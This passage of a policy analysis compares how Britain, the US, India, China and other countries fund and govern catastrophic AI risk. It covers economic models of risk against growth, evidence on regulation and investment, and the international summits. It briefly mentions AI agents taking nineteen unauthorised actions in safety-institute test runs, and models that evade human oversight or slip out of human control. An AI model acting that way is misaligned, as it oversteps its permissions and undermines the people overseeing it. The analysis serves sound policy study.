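In April 2024 Canada's government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million for a safety institute. The institute's share was about 2%, ten times the Indian figure.

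The British package of October 2026 gave the AI Security Institute £120 million out of £606 million, or 20%, but the Treasury assembled that package largely to announce security spending. Adding the £500 million that ministers had already promised for sovereign AI reduces the institute's share to 11%, and adding public spending on computing would reduce it further. Counting the other three security items as well as the institute would raise the share. The British ratio therefore depends heavily on which items are counted, whereas India published a single programme with a single total.

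For other countries, the available figures are not enough to compare safety spending with total AI spending. The French state budgeted €1.1 billion for AI from 2023 to 2025, but its safety institute borrows experts from four other bodies and so has no separate cost to compare with that total. Congress gave the American testing centre up to $10 million for 2024, but the Action Plan has no overall budget to compare it with. China and the UAE do not appear to have published separate figures for safety spending.

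Israel's state audit body coordinated a joint review by twelve such bodies, including France's, under EUROSAI, their European organisation. The resulting *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) found that fewer than half of the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget. Others included AI in wider digital or departmental spending, which makes it harder to check whether the money follows the stated priorities. The auditors called funding "a decisive test of seriousness" and recommended that governments separate money for AI projects from money for infrastructure.

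Spending ratios can mislead when the denominator combines public and private money, so the two should be kept separate. If France spent €10 million on testing models, that would be 0.9% of the €1.1 billion in planned state spending, but the same spending would be less than 0.01% of the €109 billion, mostly private, that Macron announced in 2025.

Other budgets also fund some safety work, which a ratio based on the AI strategy alone leaves out. India's national cyber emergency team collects incident reports under its own funding, and a British defence plan provided £115 million for biosecurity and incident response.

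Testing also costs much less than data centres. A good evaluation needs skilled people and access to the model, while a computing programme needs thousands of processors and the electricity to run them. A government could fund an excellent testing institute with 1% of its AI budget, and raising the share to 10% would achieve little if developers refused to hand over their models. For India, the absolute amount is therefore more informative than the percentage. About $2.5 million over five years, or $500,000 a year, would not pay for much testing of frontier models even if all of it were spent on that.

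### Eight countries against the five marks

A strategy incorporates catastrophic risk if it names the risk, funds work on it, includes access to models, creates a binding duty or power, and changes a growth decision because of the risk. Each date below is the date of the evidence. "None known" means that no case was publicly known by early December 2026.

| Country | Names the risk | Own money | Access to models | Binding duty or power | Growth decision changed |
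|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes (Sept 2026) | Yes (Oct 2026) | Yes, by agreement (Oct 2026) | No duty on developers (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
| United States | Yes (July 2025) | A little (2024) | Yes, by agreement (May 2026) | State law (Jan 2026) | One disputed case (June 2026) |
| France | In diplomacy (Nov 2026) | No separate line found (Nov 2025) | Joint tests only (July 2025) | Yes, through the EU (Aug 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
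| India | Yes, except CBRN (Nov 2025) | Almost none (Dec 2024) | No (Oct 2026) | Cyber incident reports only (Sept 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
| UAE | Barely (Sept 2024) | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
| China | Yes (Sept 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | Tests before launch, mainly of content (2023) | Mainly on content (2023) | None known (Dec 2026) |
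| South Korea | Not in the AI Basic Act (Jan 2026) | A small institute (2025) | Joint tests only (July 2025) | On paper (Jan 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
| Japan | In diplomacy (Nov 2026) | A small institute (2025) | Agreement with Anthropic (2025) | No duty on developers (May 2025) | None known (Dec 2026) |

The American entry in the last column, the June shutdown of two Anthropic models, is the most disputable. If the government acted because of the models' hacking ability, it put a catastrophic risk ahead of a leading American company's business, which no other government here is known to have done. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic leaves the motive unclear, and the order did not follow from any published rule. The shutdown is evidence that the government can stop a model, but only weak evidence that its strategy provides for doing so.

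The entries on binding duties in France and the United States also make the national strategies look stricter than they are. Both countries are marked as having such duties because companies there face real obligations, but neither national government wanted the duty it now has. The mismatch is greater for the United States, whose strategy includes removing the duty.

China could reasonably get a higher mark for powers. Its regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, and officials could use the same procedure to test for dangerous capabilities. Some influential people may want them to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the experts behind China's safety association seemed sincerely concerned about catastrophic risks and might be influencing the leadership. But until the compulsory tests change, officials can use the power mainly to control what chatbots tell the public.

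South Korea's law, unlike Britain's, includes a duty for the most powerful models, but the science ministry said in January that the duty applied to nobody. That would change if the ministry decided that a current model met the criteria.

"Joint tests only" is a low rating for France and South Korea because several institutes can test a model together without having more access than a paying customer. Japan could get more access through its agreement with Anthropic, depending on what the company shares.

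The "none known" entries reflect a lack of evidence, so a minister may have quietly turned down a project. But large changes are hard to hide. Reuters, for example, learned from its sources about the plan to disperse the UAE's giant AI campus. If any of these governments had moved or delayed a project of that size because of what a model might do, someone would probably have reported it.

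## Does safety cost growth or make it possible?

British ministers argue that safety makes growth possible, while American officials have argued that safety rules slow it. Economic models suggest that a society should give up a good deal of extra consumption to avoid even a small chance of extinction, though it should give up less if AI also makes people live longer. There is fair evidence that broad technology rules deter some investment. The evidence that assurance raises AI use comes mostly from surveys. Duties that apply only to frontier developers are less than two years old, so their cost is largely unknown.

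### How much danger is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) sets out the trade-off in a simple model. AI makes consumption per person, c, grow at a rate g each year, but each year it also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. If society runs AI for T years, c rises from 1 to e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). The best T maximizes e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c, and death has a utility of zero.

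Running AI for longer makes survivors richer and survival less likely. Jones shows that society should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, that ratio is 10. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption, so the starting value is 6. How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the shape of u:

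| | u = 6 + log c | u = 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more consumption | Every doubling adds the same amount of utility | Each doubling adds less, and utility never reaches 7 |
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 + log c | 7c − 1 |
| Consumption when society stops | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of running AI (T) | 1/δ − 6/g = 40 | About 4.5 |
| Chance of survival | 67% | 96% |

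The two societies face the same technology and danger, but one accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other only about one in twenty-five, because extra consumption loses its value faster in the second. In that society, shown in the right-hand column, even unlimited wealth could raise utility only from 6 to 7, so it could not justify a risk above one in seven. If that society ran AI for 40 years anyway, its expected utility would fall from 6 to about 4.7.

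Most estimates of how people treat risk are closer to the right-hand column. Jones also finds the assumption behind the other column unappealing, because it would justify any gamble short of certain extinction if the prize were infinite consumption. The result is also sensitive to how dangerous AI is. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, below the starting value of 6, and neither society should run AI. Jones says he made up both values of δ as illustrations.

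Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, which gives some support to India's development-first position. In the right-hand column, a country with half the American level of consumption would run AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction. But its choice would also expose people in other countries to that risk, including those who had wanted to stop sooner.

Longer lives would justify accepting much more AI risk than higher consumption would. In a second model, Jones compares a world without AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year, with one where AI raises growth to 10% after a one-off chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value quickly, as in the right-hand column, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%. If AI instead halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the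 limit would be 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value in the way extra consumption does.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the medical argument furthest. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it immediately causing extinction was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

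That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, he often recommends a delay, usually of less than ten years. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A government could accept his whole argument and still want the power to delay a release for testing. People who also care about future generations would have reason to wait longer, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

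In practice, companies choose for themselves, but all these models assume that someone chooses on behalf of everyone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, firms will race to build human-level AI even though they should expect to lose by it. Another objection is that the danger may be smaller than the models assume. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

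### What it is worth paying for safety

Even if society is going to build advanced AI, it can spend money to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

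How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

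Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it. In Britain, 1% of GDP is about £30 billion a year, roughly seventy times the £415 million for the four security items in the October 2026 package. That does not mean Britain should spend that much, since nobody knows whether the field could use it well, and each country would prefer that others paid. But current spending would look generous only under quite pessimistic assumptions about safety research.

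*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year and finds that society should still accept a one-off extinction risk of no more than 0.28%, far below Jones's 4.9%. That number should carry little weight, because the results hold only if people today consume about 47,000 times as much as the level at which life is no better than death, which leaves them almost nothing to gain from getting richer. With a ratio of 50, the same formula would allow a risk of about 9%.

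*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (November 2026), estimates the cost of slowing AI development. Its scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75% if a leading company moves at full speed, going from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months.

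In Gan's alternative, the company puts all its computing power into safety research first and then develops the stronger models. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its original path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get no AI services for the first two years, so a minister who faces an election in two years would see only the loss. Over five years, however, customers lose only 13% of the value.

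Gan calculates that the policy works only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Below that level, no policy can both keep the monthly risk near 1% and limit the delay to a year, which is about how long a rival would need to catch up.

### Does assurance make people use AI?

Testing the British argument requires a different kind of evidence, about what makes people and firms adopt AI. The largest survey is by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as human oversight and independent checks.

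The same survey gives a reason to doubt that adoption depends on trust. Two-thirds of respondents used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had grown. People evidently use many things they distrust when those things are cheap and convenient and the stakes seem low.

Experiments on labels are more encouraging. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked a representative sample of 302 people about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label made people say they were more willing to use AI, for both minor and important matters, but the researchers did not test whether people would actually use it.

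Firms often have more basic reasons for not adopting AI. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked businesses in 2023 what kept them from adopting it, they most often named difficulty finding a use for it, followed by cost and a lack of skills. A test by the AI Security Institute might help a hospital that already wants an AI agent and fears what the agent could do to patient records, but it would not help a furniture maker that cannot find a use for AI.

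The connection to catastrophic risk is even weaker. A hospital that knows the underlying model cannot help someone make a nerve agent still knows little about whether its AI agent will book the right patient into the right clinic. Assurance probably helps adoption in high-stakes work, but nobody has shown that testing for catastrophic risks does.

### Do rules drive investment away?

Researchers have studied the cost of rules in more detail, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law enforced since May 2018. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman's study of 97,717 venture capital deals between 2014 and 2019. After enforcement began, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The declines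 were largest for companies that handle a lot of data and for companies raising money for the first time.

The total loss was about $1.6 billion a year, or some 0.01% of the EU's GDP. It faded over time, and investment by Europeans did not fall significantly. The effect on growth could be disproportionately large if one of the companies that went without funding would have become very successful, but no investment study can measure that.

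*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) cites a study of 61 countries, which found that firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the GDPR. Small technology firms suffered more, while large IT service companies showed no significant loss. This supports Vance's warning that incumbents can live with rules that hurt their smaller rivals.

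The main finding is that uncertainty about the rules deters investment more consistently than the rules themselves do. In the United States, the first medical device of a new type spends about a third longer in approval than later ones, and the gap narrows once regulators publish clear guidance. Soares (2026) found that clear rules can attract investment. After the EU regulated crypto-assets, venture funding for the European exchanges and similar start-ups covered by the law rose 7% to 9% compared with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. The increase went to established companies, and early-stage funding did not change significantly.

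This evidence counts against some governments that call themselves pro-growth. Britain has been promising or considering a law on frontier AI since 2024, and the US federal government and the states have spent more than a year fighting over whose rules apply. Investors in both countries face regulatory uncertainty, while the public gets little of the protection regulation could offer.

Evidence on AI rules themselves is newer and less clear. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used data on 4.7 million European patent applications and found no absolute fall in innovation after the GDPR, the EU's climate programme or the AI Act. In AI, the EU did better than the United States. They attribute only about 2% of the research spending gap between the EU and the United States to stricter regulation.

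This result is good evidence against the claim that EU rules have crushed innovation, but it cannot show whether the AI Act has slowed it. Patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing, so data released in February 2026 could include almost no applications filed after the Act became law in August 2024. The EU also subsidised AI and chips in the same years, which may have hidden some of the harm from regulation. Start-up data are less favourable to the Act, because the EU formed fewer new AI companies relative to the United States after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The American boom that followed ChatGPT could explain part of that change.

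Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that one-third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly on data handling and safety checks. Sixty percent said they had made no such changes. The survey does not show whether the lost features were useful or whether regulators were right to stop them.

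### Duties on a handful of companies

Almost all of this research concerns rules that apply to thousands of firms. The GDPR, for example, covers dentists who keep patient lists as well as Google. Duties aimed at catastrophic risk can be much narrower. New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The Act doesn't require any filings from a start-up that builds hospital software on one of these developers' models.

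The start-up could still suffer indirectly if the developer raised its prices, released the model later or kept it out of the country. Delay would probably do the most harm. For a rough estimate, suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to growth and a testing rule delays every new model by a month. The economy would still grow at the same rate, but the gains from AI would always arrive a month late, so output would be about 0.08% lower than without the rule. In the United States, that is about $70 per person a year.

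If a life is valued at $10 million, the delay is worth $70 per person if it reduces each person's chance of dying that year by seven in a million. Jones's baseline risk of 1% over ten years is about a thousand in a million each year, so the tests would need to remove only about 0.7% of it.

A fair calculation should also count the patients who wait longer for better medicine. If AI gradually halved a death rate of 1% a year over two decades, a month's delay would cause about 21 more deaths per million people each year. To justify the delay, the tests would then have to remove about 3% of the risk. That is still a modest requirement, but tests would not meet it if they found nothing or if nobody acted on their findings. A year's delay would do twelve times as much harm, so the tests would have to remove about a third of the risk. Short, well-designed tests are therefore much easier to justify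 than long pauses, unless the risk is well above 1%.

### What aviation can teach

Supporters of the British view sometimes point to aviation, a dangerous industry that grew quickly under strict rules. In the 1920s American aviation leaders asked for federal regulation because they thought flying could not become a large business while the public considered it reckless. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers that year and about 173,000 in 1929.

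The rules were only part of the reason aviation grew. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic made flying fashionable, the government paid airlines to carry mail, and aircraft improved. The comparison shows only that a safety regime and rapid growth can coexist, though some who cite it claim more.

A later case, the Boeing 737 MAX, is closer to the present debate. American regulators had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own staff. After two crashes killed 346 people, authorities around the world grounded it in March 2019, and it did not carry American passengers again for about 21 months. The crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. A government that relies on companies to check themselves, as the White House Accord largely does, could save a few weeks before a release and lose far more after an accident.

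Aviation is a poor guide to the worst AI risks for two reasons. Regulators made flying safe largely by studying crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people and left wreckage to examine. But society may get only one attempt at keeping control of a very powerful AI, as Growiec and Prettner argue. Airlines also lose money when they are careless, because frightened passengers can stay at home. The victims of an engineered pandemic may never have bought anything from the company whose model helped to cause it, so the fear of losing customers gives that company a much weaker reason to be careful.

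### Evidence that would settle it

A government could test directly whether safety assurance increases adoption. It could offer the same AI agent to 200 hospitals, give a randomly chosen half an independent report on the agent's safety, and count how many in each group were using it a year later. A second version could add results on catastrophic misuse to the report, to find out whether buyers care about them. If the reports made no difference, ministers would have to defend frontier testing as protection for the public instead of as a way to speed up adoption.

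The burden of frontier duties should become measurable soon, now that the European Commission can enforce its rules. Researchers can compare each new model's release dates in Europe, the United States and Asia, and check whether the European version lacks any features. Developers could also publish how many staff and weeks they spend on compliance. If European customers usually got the same model within a month of its release elsewhere, the American objection to such duties would be hard to defend. Delays of six months or repeated withdrawals would make the objection much stronger.

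The productivity of safety research is harder to measure, although both Jones's spending estimate and Gan's policy depend on it. Researchers could give several teams the same model, with known dangerous behaviours, and different amounts of time and computing power to correct it. Independent testers would then try to bring the behaviours back. The results would give governments a first measurement of how much safety a month of delay can add, but only for current models, since the same methods may fail on more capable ones.

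## What can a country without frontier developers do about the risk?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so many other governments leave catastrophic risk out of their strategies. But outside the European Union, no authority has the job of managing that risk on their behalf, so they cannot sensibly leave it to others. A country without frontier developers can still protect its own systems, attach conditions to what it buys and share the cost of testing with a few other countries. So far these countries have signed many declarations but adopted few binding duties, and the most ambitious current proposals need American or Chinese consent.

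### Why no state pays alone

Suppose that testing every new frontier model for a year costs 10, and that the tests reduce the danger by an amount worth 3 to each of 20 states. The tests are worth 60 in total, six times their cost. But a state that paid for them alone would spend 10 and get back 3, so no state does. If all 20 split the cost equally, each would pay 0.5 and end up 2.5 better off, but each would do better still by free-riding, which means letting the other 19 pay.

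A coalition can work without all 20 states. If four split the cost, each pays 2.5 for a benefit of 3, so they gain a little even if the other sixteen contribute nothing. The group is also fairly stable. If one member left, the other three would owe 3.33 each, more than the tests are worth to them, and would stop paying, so the one that left would lose its benefit too. In a group of five, each pays 2, and a member could leave knowing that the other four would keep paying. Large cost-sharing agreements therefore tend to lose members until one more departure would make the rest stop paying.

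The same reasoning helps explain why governments find it easier to fund defences than to restrain developers. A country keeps most of the benefit when it secures its own hospitals, but shares it with the whole world when it makes a foreign model safer.

Some division of labour is still sensible, because twenty institutes running the same test on the same model would waste most of their money. Portugal can reasonably leave frontier testing to the European Commission, but Jamaica and Malawi have no such body to rely on. A government that leaves the risk to others should at least state in its strategy who is handling it and what the country contributes in return.

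### Reasons to act anyway

For some states the benefit is much larger than 3, because AI-enabled attacks reach them regardless of what they build. India has more to lose than most because it has a single main payments system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incidents disclosed in summer 2026 included nineteen unauthorised actions by agents, which Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in ten test runs.

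A country may also be unable to get the best tools for its own defence, as happened to American allies when the US government restricted access to new models in June and September 2026. A country with skilled testers can at least study the models that attackers are using, and it can offer its testing skills in return for access.

Other countries have things that frontier developers need. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) points out that Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. The UAE has cheap electricity and public wealth, and a Chatham House paper on sovereign AI says these gave it the leverage to secure a deal to host OpenAI's data centre. Britain is skilled at testing AI, and India and the EU have hundreds of millions of customers.

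Control over chipmaking equipment gives a country limited power over AI developers. Since 2019 the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, at American urging. It has not used its control over those machines to demand safer models from an American company. Doing so would be risky because ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about how much a large market's rules change what companies do elsewhere. When the EU introduced its privacy law, many firms rebuilt their data systems to comply and then used the new systems everywhere. A frontier developer, however, could sell the same model in every country and give the extra documents only to European customers, which would make nobody else safer. Others reply that the EU's code of practice requires safeguards in the model itself, and that making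 a different model for each market costs too much. Both sides may be right about different duties. A developer can easily send incident reports only to Brussels, but if it trains a model to refuse requests about pathogens, customers elsewhere will probably get the same model.

### What these countries have put into law

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions concerned uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, so officials usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they can act.

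Outside the EU, none of the twenty placed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models to assess risks, but the study counts that as a separate duty. Wealth does not explain which countries act, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

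The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose views Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks such countries should mostly give up trying to constrain frontier developers. He argues that the AI Act has faltered and that no international agreement can bind a US government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks these countries would achieve more by governing how people use AI within their borders.

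Leicht is right that a small country can do a lot this way, but rules for users do not protect those users from an agent that someone else has lost control of. His criticism of the AI Act applies more to the delayed rules on high-risk uses than to the duties on frontier models, which are already enforceable. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries can fill gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. A duty to report serious AI incidents would be an obvious start.

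### Four summits

Since 2023, a series of summits has brought together countries with and without frontier developers. Each summit produced a non-binding statement that governments could sign.

| Summit | Theme | Catastrophic risk in the final text | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with concern about cyberattacks, biotechnology and control | No country that attended |
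| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A plan to work on thresholds for severe risks, including biological and chemical weapons | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action": public-interest AI, jobs and investment | None by name; praise for the safety work of the first two summits | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact": development and access | None by name; general support for secure and trustworthy AI | No leading AI power |

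Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that China and the United States were among them. Most of the others had no frontier developer, so they were expressing concern about systems they would not build themselves.

The Seoul summit produced the most substantive agreements. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of a model that helps with biological or chemical weapons. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reports that the ministers also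 treated models that find ways to evade human oversight as a severe risk, and that China attended their meeting but did not join the agreement.

A shared threshold would have let a country without developers ask a precise question, such as whether a model on sale there exceeded the limit for biological weapons risk. The ministers had planned to develop proposals over the following months, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. In November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul, critics of the Paris Call were still asking for common limits.

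### Did the summits move from safety to investment?

The record mostly supports the claim that the international AI summits shifted their focus from safety to investment. The summit title no longer included the word "safety" after Bletchley, and the Paris and New Delhi statements did not mention catastrophe. Macron opened the Paris meeting with €109 billion of investment announcements, and at New Delhi Indian ministers counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

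Defenders of the later summits reply that a narrow agenda suited only a few rich countries. A health minister in a country with unreliable electricity has little reason to attend a meeting about thresholds for frontier models. About sixty countries supported the Paris statement, and more than eighty, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the one in New Delhi. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

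This is a good reason to add subjects such as skills and computing power, but not to drop catastrophic risk. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the UAE all signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which covers thresholds for severe risks. The two governments that refused to sign in Paris were those of rich countries. A better explanation for dropping the subject is that the hosts wanted investment and the new US administration disliked talk of safety. The mild New Delhi text did bring the United States back, but it committed its signatories to very little.

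On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Participants discussed keeping frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of processors for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Britain is a borderline case of a country without frontier developers, because Google DeepMind works in London but belongs to an American company.

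Burnham wants G20 members to agree on his four guardrails in a Manchester Compact during Britain's 2027 presidency. The guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will share the institute's expertise with other countries. That could be very useful to a government with no testers of its own, since Britain has already paid much of the cost, which was 10 in the free-riding example.

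Some of the guardrails are more practical than others. The first includes the aim that AI does what people want, which no developer could honestly certify. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's directors had just told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Testers could, however, check whether a company notices a misbehaving agent and how quickly it can shut the agent down, so a useful standard would probably start with those checks.

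Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, compares the plan with Gordon Brown's G20 presidency. In 2009 Brown brought leaders together to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crash, and they created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate it. The board cannot force banks to do anything, but its standards matter because finance ministries and central banks put them into national rules and enforce them.

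Britain has no equivalent power over frontier developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated law. This order has a practical advantage, because a developer would rather meet one standard than twenty. But if the G20 agreed on independent checks in late 2027, Britain would only then start drafting the law needed to require them. It could instead prepare the bill now and add the technical details later.

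The larger difficulty is getting agreement, because the G20 works by consensus and its members have already endorsed American-backed principles that advise against new regulators. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham could go ahead with a smaller group, which could pay for tests and share the results but could not commit the governments with authority over the leading laboratories.

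### The call from Bridgetown

In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, as well as help for countries that cannot afford to carry these out. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he urged the Security Council to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and on ways to verify risks.

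The UN gives a voice to countries that the G20 leaves out. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But General Assembly resolutions do not bind companies, and the United States and China can each veto a binding measure in the Security Council. Secretary-General Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to lead the negotiations.

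Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wants the kill switch to be "a condition of the sale". It would let Barbados stop a faulty model from running the country's public services, but it would not stop an agent on a foreign server from attacking a bank, so compensation matters more in that case. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and might not get either term alone, but several Caribbean governments buying AI services together would have a better chance.

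In a video message to the summit, Macron proposed using larger markets in a similar way, by making acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of access. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call by then. The Call requires little of developers, but a condition of access would at least apply to companies that had refused to sign.

Finland and Norway have also tried to lead. Their leaders issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister thought the participants had heeded it.

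### Coalitions of middle powers

Researchers have proposed more ambitious roles for middle powers, countries with some economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier developer. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, recommends that Europe build a jointly governed laboratory with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which it calls "bridge powers". The laboratory would be modelled on the physics centre CERN and would have frontier-scale computing to train models and do safety research. CFG also wants Europe to develop ways to verify international agreements, including tracking AI chips and keeping tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change to a record.

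Verification may be the most useful of these ideas because rivals need it and cannot easily provide it for each other. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, neither would want the other's engineers inside its data centres. Inspectors from a third country could attach sealed logs to the processors to record how many processors worked together and for how long, then compare the logs with the runs each government had declared. They would question any mismatch before the model was finished. They would still need to find any data centres that a government had not declared.

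*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, gives middle powers a smaller part. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from advancing towards superintelligence, and would be the first members of its governing council. Other states could join the council if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands and Taiwan might qualify because of their roles in the chip supply chain, but Barbados would not.

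The two plans are based on different views of where influence comes from. A shared laboratory would give its members knowledge and a model of their own. But it would also add another frontier developer to the race, so it needs strict safety rules from the start. The draft treaty more realistically reflects who can stop dangerous development today, but it would give most of the people exposed to the risk no vote on the council.

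### Should access come first?

In a January 2026 paper for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, Song and colleagues instead put secure access to frontier models and computing first among seven recommendations. In the foreword, Blair calls failure to get and use the best systems "one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today".

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, while around 160 countries have no AI data centre. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and trying would take money from clinics and schools. Access to the newest models also helps with one kind of catastrophic risk, because a bank with an old model would struggle to defend itself against attackers with a new one.

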